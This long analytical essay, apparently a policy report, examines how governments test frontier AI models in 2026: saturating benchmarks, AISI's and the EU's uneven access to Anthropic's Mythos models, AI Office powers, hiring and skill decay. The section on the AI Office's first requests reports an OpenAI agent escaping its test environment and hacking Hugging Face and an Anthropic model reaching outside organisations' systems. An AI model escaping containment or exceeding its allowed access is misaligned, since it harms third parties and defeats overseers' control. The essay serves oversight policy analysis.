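The doubling time is more robust than the individual horizons. It changed by no more than 10% in any of ErnestScribbler's variations on METR's analysis. But public data could not show whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend might be wrong.

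Changing the tests can itself distort the trend. METR's February estimate of 12 hours and its November figure of 27 hours come from different tasks. Together they imply that horizons doubled only about every eight months, but this apparent slowdown may be due entirely to the change of tasks. To continue a trend across two suites, evaluators have to run some of the older models on the new tasks, so they need continued access to models that developers may want to retire.

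Forecasts have also erred in both directions. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March Cotra thought this was much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, on harder tasks. A purchaser would do better to plan for a range of dates than for the fourteenth month.

### Who should write the next test

Even with this uncertainty, the figures support keeping test designers permanently at work somewhere. If a suite lasts 14 months and its replacement takes six to build, work on the replacement has to begin about eight months after the first suite is introduced. A department that hired consultants for each suite and then let them go would spend much of its time hiring. Its officials might also not notice that the current tests had stopped working, since a saturated test still produces a score.

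Permanent staff did not prevent gaps at AISI or METR. From May to November, METR had no reliable way to measure horizons above 16 hours. But both organisations recognised the problem and told their readers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes heavy investment in hiring, so a specialist organisation with years of experience did not think its existing staff were enough.

A regulator could buy tests from companies instead of employing the designers itself, as CAISI did in effect when it worked with Scale on a chemistry benchmark. Contracts need not take two years or deliver everything at once. A government could sign a standing agreement under which a supplier provides new tasks every three months and replaces any that leak or become too easy. That would deal with most of the procurement problem.

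A regulator could also ask the public for new tests. In November 2024 AISI offered a bounty for new evaluations and for scaffolds to help assess dangerous capabilities. Open competitions bring in ideas that a small team would miss, but the organisers still have to judge the entries, and participants know at least part of what is in the test. Such competitions suit ordinary software or reasoning tasks better than tests based on classified information about attacks.

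AI models could take over some of the work too. In 2026 METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff found nothing they produced useful, but that result may become outdated as quickly as the tests do. Even now, a model could plausibly help to write variations on a good task, build the software around it and look for unintended shortcuts, while people choose what to measure. Letting a model write the test it will take is an obvious problem, so a regulator would at least want to use a different developer's model.

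The buyer has to specify what the tests should measure, whoever writes them. For AISI's planned ranges with active defenders, the buyer must decide how much access the attacker starts with, how quickly the defenders respond, and whether an attack that sets off an alarm but still finishes counts as a success. The same model could look dangerous under lenient rules and harmless under strict ones. A supplier can explain these choices, but the government has to know which kind of attack it is worried about.

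The buyer also needs to check the finished work before accepting it. At a minimum, it should ask for evidence that a person or program has solved each task, because when every model fails, the scores can't distinguish a hard task from an impossible one. It should run several existing models of known and differing ability to see whether the test separates them. It should read a sample of transcripts to check whether the models fail for the intended reasons. It should also count the tasks near the top of the range, because a supplier could advertise "tasks up to 400 hours" when the suite contains only one that long.

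A supplier that also sells training data to developers could be tempted to sell them something similar to the test, so the government's contract should prohibit that and give the government the right to inspect. The contract should also say when a test counts as worn out. For example, it might require new tasks once any model passes 80% of the hardest group. If the government waited until models passed nearly all of them, it would have no useful measure while the supplier prepared new tasks.

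All this takes people who know how evaluations go wrong, much as it takes experience to interpret a score like GPT-5.6 Sol's. A handful would probably be enough, and they could come from METR or a developer. They would need to keep running tests, or at least work alongside people who do, or their specifications would soon be out of date for new models. Such a team would be a smaller commitment than a national laboratory, but most procurement departments don't have one.

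A regulator may also be able to use tests that another public body maintains. In July 2026 NIST unveiled a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If developers have never seen the data, they cannot have trained on the answers. A shared platform could also spare regulators from designing their own tests. NIST would still have to refresh the data as models improved, so the arrangement would still need permanent staff, but at a central agency.

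Evaluators can sometimes get more use out of an old test by scoring it more strictly. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly on each independent attempt, so the test is nearly saturated. If evaluators give credit only when the model gets a question right five times in a row, its score falls to about 86%, since 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86. This consistency matters in everyday use, where people ask a model the same sort of thing many times, and measuring it takes no secret information or government staff.

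Scoring old tasks more strictly cannot show whether a model could break into a well-defended network. To test that, AISI needs to know how attackers and defenders behave now, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises British organisations on cyber attacks. A private supplier could build a simulated network for such a test, but it would need some of this information from the government, and the government would need someone who could tell whether the supplier had used it properly.

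## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: who was able to test it

A team that can build and interpret hacking tests still needs a model to run them on. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model publicly, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give the model to organisations that could use it to repair important software before attackers had a similar model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, formed the inner circle. About 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also received access. AISI also tested the model. The European Commission did not get to test it, although it was about to gain far more legal power over developers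 than any British body had.

### Six days in London, five months in Brussels

AISI published its assessment on 13 April, six days after the announcement. Two days later, the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the risk and how to respond to it (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). Even AISI's lightest tests take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, so its staff probably received the model before the announcement.

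Outsiders had reason to want a second opinion, because a company can gain from describing its product as dangerously powerful. The law firm CMS acknowledged in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that sceptics would suspect a publicity stunt. Some sceptics later pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview was a real advance over earlier models, but its test networks had no defenders, so it could not say whether the model would get through good defences. It advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, and keep thorough logs.

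In the EU, POLITICO asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies about the model. Only Germany's agency, the BSI, said it had opened talks with Anthropic. Those talks gave it some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that on 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament that her office's discussions had not led to access either. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

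OpenAI then offered the Commission access to its own new model, which could also find and exploit security flaws. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the discussions for OpenAI, said the aim was to make sure European institutions and utilities were "properly defended". OpenAI was offering the model as a tool for defenders, not asking the Commission to judge whether it was safe to release.

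ENISA waited longer for Anthropic's models. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, to selected partners in June. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised ENISA access at about that time. But the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, which cut ENISA off, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

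| Model | AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Published results on 13 April | AI Office still without access on 6 May |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Testing it by July | ENISA testing it by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Tested it in the week of its release | ENISA testing it by 11 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Anthropic did not submit it before release | Still closed to ENISA on 10 September |

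### What each government could do

In April, AISI could test the model under conditions it chose, compare the results with those from its earlier tests, and tell ministers what it found before publishing anything. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had already acted on its findings. But if Anthropic had refused to hand over the model, Britain could not have forced it to. And if AISI had concluded that the model was too dangerous even for the Glasswing companies, it could only have asked Anthropic to stop.

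In April 2026 the Commission had a law covering the most capable models but could not yet enforce it. From 2 August, almost four months later, it would be able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover for refusing to let it evaluate such a model. In May, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, could say only that the Commission would secure access "if needed" once its powers began. CMS noted that the Commission could designate Mythos as a model with systemic risk, apparently even without evaluating it. But designation would not have shown the Commission what the model could do, and CMS doubted that it would be productive.

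Lawyers also disagreed about whether the AI Act applied to Mythos Preview. Most of its duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, and it was not clear that Anthropic had done this. Laura Caroli, a researcher who had helped draft the Act, thought this was why the EU had been sidelined. But under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service offered in the EU. Farrell argues that the Act applies to any model planned for the European market from pre-training onwards. CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research and testing before release.

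The Europeans' loss is easy to overstate. Any official in Berlin or Brussels could read AISI's assessment the day it appeared and pass on the same advice. Sioli's office had analysed the model without access to it and concluded that its capabilities were significant. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the same hearing that companies were already successfully repairing their software with less sophisticated models.

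The Europeans could not ask their own questions, for example about equipment that European power grids use and British ones do not. They also did not know which flaws the Glasswing partners were finding, so they could not help European operators fix them sooner. A testing laboratory at the AI Office would have solved only part of that problem, because the findings belonged to the partners. On the more basic question of how dangerous the model was, one competent public tester served every government that could read its report. That works only while developers give the tester access to their models and the tester remains free to publish.

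### Does technical capacity earn access?

The Decoder argues that Europe's real problem was the lack of a body that could deal with Anthropic on the same technical level. AISI, by contrast, had more than 100 technical staff. A developer that gives such a team its model can expect to learn about faults it missed and be fairly confident that the testers will keep the model secure. The developer has less to gain from an agency that is still learning how to test models.

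This fits what happened in April but not afterwards. AISI was presumably no less skilled in September, yet Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1. ENISA took five months to go from having no access to testing two frontier models, and that is very little time to build an evaluation team. When OpenAI approached the Commission in May, the Commission's testers were no more proven than in April. Access changed a great deal while capacity probably changed little. Skill may help a government get a model before anyone else has assessed it, but it did not guarantee access to the next one.

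Britain and the EU also differed in more than technical skill. AISI had tested Anthropic's models before, so sharing Mythos Preview with it was close to routine, whereas sharing it with the BSI would have been new. In 2024 Britain and the United States had agreed to share evaluation methods and exchange staff. AISI formed many of these relationships by doing useful tests, so they are hard to separate from its technical capacity. But they suggest that a government that hired an equally good team tomorrow would still have to wait for developers to trust it.

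Anthropic had a good security reason to restrict the model. Every additional holder of a hacking tool increases the risk of theft or misuse, and one laboratory with established procedures is easier to trust than 27 national agencies. But Anthropic shared the model with about 50 companies and other organisations, and it is hard to believe that all of them could protect it better than Germany's national cybersecurity agency. They probably qualified because they ran or maintained software that Anthropic wanted repaired, which has little to do with skill at evaluating AI.

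The US government's influence was clearer later in the year than in April. When the model was announced, the White House was reportedly seeking it for its own agencies, and if it was pressing Anthropic to exclude foreigners, AISI's access is hard to explain. Constantin points out that the organisations that kept the preview after the June export order did so because of the order's terms, not on merit. Developers had previously chosen who could use their models, but by July the administration was deciding this for the newest ones, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

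### Did Europe's own rules keep it out?

In an article for CEPA, an American think tank, Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry, blamed Europe's exclusion from the preview on a decade of misguided regulation, Europe's lack of AI expertise and Washington's distrust of its allies. She called the exclusion a "rational choice". A developer that places a model like Mythos on the European market must document it, assess its risks, subject it to adversarial testing and cooperate with the AI Office. Anthropic may have avoided these obligations by keeping the model in a closed preview.

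A developer may also hesitate to reveal a model's faults to a regulator's testers if the regulator can later fine the developer for those faults. AISI can't fine anybody, which may be part of the reason developers have been so open with it. If so, a government that gave its testers enforcement powers would gain a right to see models but might lose some of the candour that makes early testing useful.

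The evidence only weakly supports the claim that regulation was the main cause. Anthropic had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, as had OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI faced the same potential fines and offered the Commission a model anyway. The 12 companies at the centre of Glasswing were all American, so none was British either, though Britain had no such law. ENISA also received Mythos 5 after the Commission could impose fines, when a developer afraid of the law should have been more reluctant to share it. The new powers may even have helped, though Anthropic had promised access before they took effect.

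Ilves calls for a secure European evaluation facility, a confidential route for testing sensitive models under the AI Act, and agreements with the United States, Britain and Ukraine, but does not propose repealing the rules. The article also observes that delaying a fine does not build a laboratory. Ilves's proposals imply that the lack of a laboratory mattered at least as much as the law did.

### Washington asks to test first

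In May the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argued that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI (*'Dangerous' Mythos Is Showcasing London's AI Skills*). In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only, without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute (*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

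On 24 September POLITICO reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, so either US agencies had already finished testing that model or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

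The request had a precedent in a June executive order, under which developers would voluntarily give US agencies up to 30 days with a model before it went to organisations outside the government (ARY News, *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*). But the timing was awkward for Britain because Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI can test a model that is already on sale as any customer can, but without the helpful-only version it asks developers to supply.

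The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October the British government announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). If that included Mythos 5.1, AISI had waited more than five weeks for it. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, models' time horizons grow by about a quarter in five weeks, so the delay alone did limited damage to AISI's knowledge. AISI's lack of any say in how long the delay would last was more serious. If the White House had not changed its mind, AISI could not have ended the delay through the quality of its staff or its good relations with developers.

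### Britain's debate about a legal duty

Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that legislation was possible, but that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave AISI access to recent core models before deployment (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026)). Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. In October, the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

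In November the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers over model access. It points out that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent researchers to have access to advanced models before commercial release and compared this to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

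The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing the following day. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and Reynolds warned that if Britain legislated alone it could lose access to the technology it needs to deal with the risks. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the government would prefer an international agreement and hopes to advance one during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

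The events of 2026 don't strongly support Reynolds's fear, though it is reasonable, because Britain is a smaller market than the EU and developers could more easily do without it. Anthropic and OpenAI both had models under test at ENISA after the EU's enforcement powers began, while Britain lost early access even though it had passed no law. A British legal duty might also have helped in September, because the White House had made a request, not an order, and the companies could have cited the duty as a reason to refuse. It would have helped much less against the June export order, since a developer that could not obey both governments would almost certainly have obeyed its own.

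If the duty covered only models released in Britain, it would have missed Mythos 5.1, much as the AI Act may have missed Mythos Preview. To cover such cases, the law would have to apply to models that a developer had finished but not yet offered to British customers. Britain would find that hard to enforce against a company whose models and engineers are mostly abroad. Parliament would also have to decide what developers must submit. eWeek raises the question of whether testing should cover the model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and an internet connection.

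## The EU AI Office: hiring specialists and keeping their knowledge current

The European Union already has the kind of law that Britain is debating. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information from AI developers, test their models and fine them. The AI Office exercises these powers for the Commission, and it has to find people with the skills to do so on public-sector pay, in a field where methods quickly become outdated.

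### What the Commission can do

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission's powers are meant to escalate. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of any general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation, reports on the model and summaries of its training data. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if its scientific panel, a group of outside experts, formally alerts it to large-scale risks. Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

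The European Commission can appoint independent experts to test models instead of doing it itself, according to its summary of *Article 92*. It can also request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A further regulation, which took effect on 10 August, covers how those experts are selected, how they get access and how confidential information is protected (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The EU therefore has a legal right to evaluate models, but its law leaves open whether it needs its own laboratory.

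Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for withholding information or refusing access, but Article 101 of the Act sets the 3% maximum for those failures too.

Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if these don't settle its concerns. In these dialogues the company's engineers explain their own tests, so the officials need to know enough to notice a weak answer.

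### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most advanced ones, got additional questions.

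The AI Office soon questioned OpenAI and Anthropic more closely. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October.

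The scientific panel held a special meeting that day and afterwards contributed its own questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), the AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any of these cases had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

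On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore used the first of its powers but had not yet opened formal proceedings over the incidents.

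### What lawyers could do alone

Lawyers could have done much of this work, including identifying which companies the Act covers, checking whether each had published a copyright policy, setting deadlines and noticing when a company had left a question blank. The largest dispute about the incidents is also legal, because the Act exempts research and both models escaped during testing. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts doubted that the Act reaches that far.

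Lawyers would have had more trouble judging what the documents said. Suppose a company writes that it ran its agent in an isolated environment. An engineer would ask which outside services the agent could reach, who held the passwords and whether anyone was watching the logs during the test. The response to a request for "all" breaches also depends on what counts as a breach. An agent that reads a file outside its assigned folder has arguably broken containment, but a developer that counts only attacks on other companies could honestly report far fewer cases than one that includes such incidents.

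The technical skill needed here was mostly in computer security. The AI Office could not have found out whether OpenAI's test environment had a security flaw by running tests on OpenAI's model. The job descriptions in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) fit this mix of work. Lawyers and technologists work together on teams that investigate possible breaches of the Act, but only the technologists develop and run evaluations.

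Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview companies' staff during an investigation. A lawyer can establish what a witness knew and when, but if an engineer says a safeguard was technically impossible, someone on the Commission's side has to know whether that is true.

So far, enforcement has required some technical staff but no in-house evaluation. That could change quickly, because if the replies leave doubts about what a model can do, the next step under the Act is to test it.

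### Who is there to do the work

After Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with AISI but not with the Commission, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

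The total overstates the size of the enforcement team. The European Commission lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and "societal good", but only the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit are recruiting for enforcement. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just for supervising general-purpose models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the two enforcement units to have over 200 staff much sooner, arguing in an article republished by European Business Review that they had to move "at the same pace as the technology".

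The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in September 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Nine months later it had grown by only about 15. Slow recruitment and departures could each explain the shortfall, and the staff totals don't show which mattered more.

At that time the safety unit also had no head, and the office had no lead scientific adviser to oversee the science of its evaluations. Applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. About 20 months later, the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that it had chosen Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

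Ordinary specialists also wait to be hired. In the first recruitment round, applications closed on 27 March 2024 and interviews were likely to run from late spring to autumn. That round and another in July produced 27 technology specialists. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited.

The next large intake will come in 2027, when the Commission expects to have about 40 contract posts for technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, if the budget allows. Contracts last one year and can be extended to a total of six. Candidates must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass the EU's standard selection tests. The skills listed for technologists include attacking models, studying their inner workings and securing their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model),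 though no candidate needs all of them.

Pay makes it harder to hire specialists. The Future of Life Institute estimated in 2024 that a specialist with two years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner would take home about €4,180 a month, rising to about €6,170 with more than five years' experience and two small children. Transformer found advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, with low taxes, whereas technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn over a million dollars. The AI Office still attracted a researcher from Oxford and RAND, another from AISI and a recruit from Google, so some good people will accept lower pay, perhaps because no company can offer them legal power over the whole industry.

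| | AI Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 140 (June 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Technical staff | Most of a safety unit of over 40, plus some in other units | More than 100 |
| Money | €46.5 million, reported in 2025 | £100 million at the start; now £66 million a year |
| Nationality | EU citizens only | Nearly all nationalities for many technical roles |
| Power to compel developers | Yes | No |

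The funding figures are only roughly comparable, because the table lists a single reported sum for the AI Office and an annual budget for AISI. AISI also spends part of its budget on research grants, and it says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the British government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. AISI can also pay more than normal civil service rates.

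CAISI has had far less money than either. Congress allowed up to $10 million in the 2024 budget to establish it. It has partly compensated by borrowing expertise. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce on national security testing with other parts of the government, including the Departments of Defense and Energy, which already employed specialists in weapons and cyber attacks. The AI Office has no national security departments to draw on, because those belong to the member states.

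The AI Office can also use contractors instead of recruiting specialists. In 2025 the Commission announced a tender worth about €9 million for technical assistance with AI safety. Five of its six lots cover particular dangers, such as loss of control and cyber attacks, for which contractors will model the risks and develop evaluations. The sixth covers software for testing agents. The tender gives the office access to specialists it could not hire on its own pay scale. But it is worth about an eighth of what AISI spends in a year, and the office still needs the staff who are hardest to recruit to judge the contractors' work.

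### How fast technical knowledge dates

The best measured evidence on outdated skills concerns technical jobs in general. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), the economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray compared American online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. For each occupation, they took the share of advertisements that asked for a given skill in each year and added up the changes:

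skill change = Σ | share in 2019 − share in 2007 |,

where Σ means a sum over all skills and the bars mean that a fall counts as much as a rise. If the share of advertisements asking for one programming language fell from 60% to 20% while the share asking for another rose from zero to 50%, those two skills would contribute 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

Technical occupations changed especially fast by this measure. Deming and Noray also found that graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering earn much more than other graduates at first, but their advantage shrinks rapidly. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that it fell by more than half in the first decade of work. Their explanation is that people normally become more valuable with experience, but in fast-changing jobs some of what they learned earlier loses its value as they learn more.

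The study supports the idea that technical skills become outdated, but it doesn't show how quickly this happens in AI evaluation. It measures what employers ask for and pay for, not how well people do their jobs. Its data also end in 2019, before today's language models existed, and evaluation has probably changed faster since then. For instance, AISI's discovery that newer models benefit from much larger computing budgets overturned a sensible testing practice within about two years.

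An illustration shows what is at stake. Suppose that half of the practical knowledge in the field is replaced every 18 months. This figure is an assumption, not a measurement. Someone who stops practising then holds a share of current knowledge equal to

2^(−*t*/18)

after *t* months. After three years, two such periods have passed, and the person holds a quarter of what is current. The table also shows a slower rate, with half the knowledge replaced every five years.

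| Time out of practice | Half replaced every 18 months | Half replaced every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 79% | 93% |
| 1 year | 63% | 87% |
| 18 months | 50% | 81% |
| 3 years | 25% | 66% |
| 6 years | 6% | 44% |

A specialist who spent the full six years in Brussels reading documents would end up knowing almost nothing current if knowledge goes out of date at the faster assumed rate, but would still be quite useful at the slower one. The case for constant hands-on practice therefore depends heavily on how fast knowledge goes out of date, which is only a guess.

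### Keeping staff current

The most direct way to keep specialists' knowledge current is to let them run tests as part of their jobs. They can practise on models already on sale, without waiting for a case that justifies an evaluation under Article 92. They would then meet new problems as they arise and build practical skill that is hard to pass on in writing. This requires computing, engineers to maintain the equipment, and time that would otherwise go to investigations. In a unit of about 40 people, giving everybody one day a week for testing would use the equivalent of eight full-time staff.

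Secondments, in which officials work for a time at another organisation, need no laboratory. Their frequency matters as well as their length. Suppose an official spends a quarter of their time with an active testing team and returns fully up to date, and the share of current knowledge they hold then halves every 18 months. Spending six months with the team in every two years would leave the official with an average of 72% of current knowledge between secondments. Spending three months there every year would raise that to 85%, if three months is long enough to catch up. Shorter, more frequent stays would also cause more disruption, and the host would have to spend part of each visit explaining its work again.

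An official seconded to a developer would have access to the newest models and the people who know them best, but may later find it awkward to investigate those people. Seconding a developer's employees to the AI Office is worse, because they would see confidential information about rivals and then return to their employer. AISI or METR would be a safer host for officials, though both rely on developers for access to new models.

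Fixed-term contracts bring in new people who have just been doing the work elsewhere. The six-year limit on the AI Office's contracts guarantees some of this turnover, whether or not that was its purpose. But when hiring is slow, turnover leaves posts empty. Suppose the safety unit has 40 posts, people stay for three years on average, and each post then stands empty for nine months. Each post is vacant for 9 months out of every 45, or 20% of the time, so about eight are empty at any moment. If people stay for the full six years, between four and five are empty. The office could also reduce vacancies by recruiting before somebody leaves, which is easy enough when the end of the contract is known years in advance.

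Figures on departures are scarce. Based on public LinkedIn profiles, Transformer counted at least two AI Office employees who moved to AISI during 2025. The count covers only one destination, so it can't be used to calculate a departure rate. The AI Office has also gained experience from AISI, where one of its early safety specialists had worked.

Staff moves between regulators and developers are a harder problem because they can create conflicts of interest. An official who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason not to annoy it, and one who comes from Google may still own its shares or trust its methods too readily. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in early 2025 and later took a senior post at Anthropic, whose models the institute had tested. Nothing suggests that this affected any test. But companies that want people who understand government testing will recruit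 from the few places that do it.

Research on other agencies is mixed on how much harm it does when staff leave for the private sector. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending the agency's targets had, on the whole, been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show their skill. An AI evaluator could be tempted either way, since a developer might want to hire someone who finds real faults or someone who went easy on it.

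The AI Office's contracts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules, and the EU's general staff rules let an institution restrict or forbid certain jobs for two years after somebody leaves. Strict use of that power would suit career officials better than people on one-year contracts, because few machine-learning researchers would accept a year in Brussels if it might shut them out of their field's main employers for the next two. The office could do less damage with narrower rules that require staff to sell their shares in developers, keep them off cases involving a recent employer, and take them off a case as soon as they apply for a job with the company concerned.

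The scientific panel gives the Commission current knowledge from experts it does not employ. Most of the panel's 60 members are academics, and all are appointed for renewable terms of 24 months. The citizenship rule for staff does not apply to them, and the European Commission lists 13 members under countries outside the EU, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also sits on AISI's advisory board. The panel could therefore help with the October requests before the AI Office had filled any of the posts planned for 2027.

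But the panel can't replace full-time staff. Its members have other jobs, and a formal alert about a model needs at least a simple majority under the regulation on the panel (European Commission). Many academics also have less contact with unreleased models than AISI's testers do. The people with the most recent experience tend to have the closest ties to the industry. Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, whose standing would rise if the Commission adopted its methods. Members must sign a confidentiality declaration, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Abate, the AI Office's own adviser, is also listed as a member, so the panel's advice is not entirely separate from the office it advises.

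### Do the fundamentals last?

A critic could reply that most of this worry is about tools, and that statistics, experimental design and computer security change slowly. A good scientist can learn a new testing program in a week, and someone who understands sampling will know to ask how many times the testers ran the model. Several of the faults that evaluators have found in their own work, such as leaked answers and impossible tasks, would be familiar to anyone who has set an exam.

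The earlier illustration can allow for this. Suppose that 40% of what an evaluator needs never dates and that the other 60% halves every 18 months. After three years out of practice, the person would retain

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55,

or 55% instead of 25%. After six years, the figure would be about 44% instead of 6%. Someone with strong foundations should also relearn the rest faster than a beginner could learn it. On these assumptions the AI Office would do better to retrain experienced people than to replace them regularly with new ones.

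Specialists still need recent practice, despite this objection. A statistician knows to ask about the computing budget, but needs current experience to know that a two-million-token limit, once reasonable for a cyber test, may now hide much of what a model can do. An experienced security engineer knows to ask how a test environment is isolated, but may underestimate how persistently a new model will try to escape it. A developer's inadequate answer to either question could sound reasonable to someone whose knowledge was three years old.

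The AI Office therefore has reason to keep a permanent core of scientists and investigators who test models regularly, and to use secondees and contractors for specialised work. Its contracts make this difficult because they require specialists to leave after six years spent learning both evaluation and EU enforcement.

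## The Fable 5 order, June 2026: judging a reported safeguard failure

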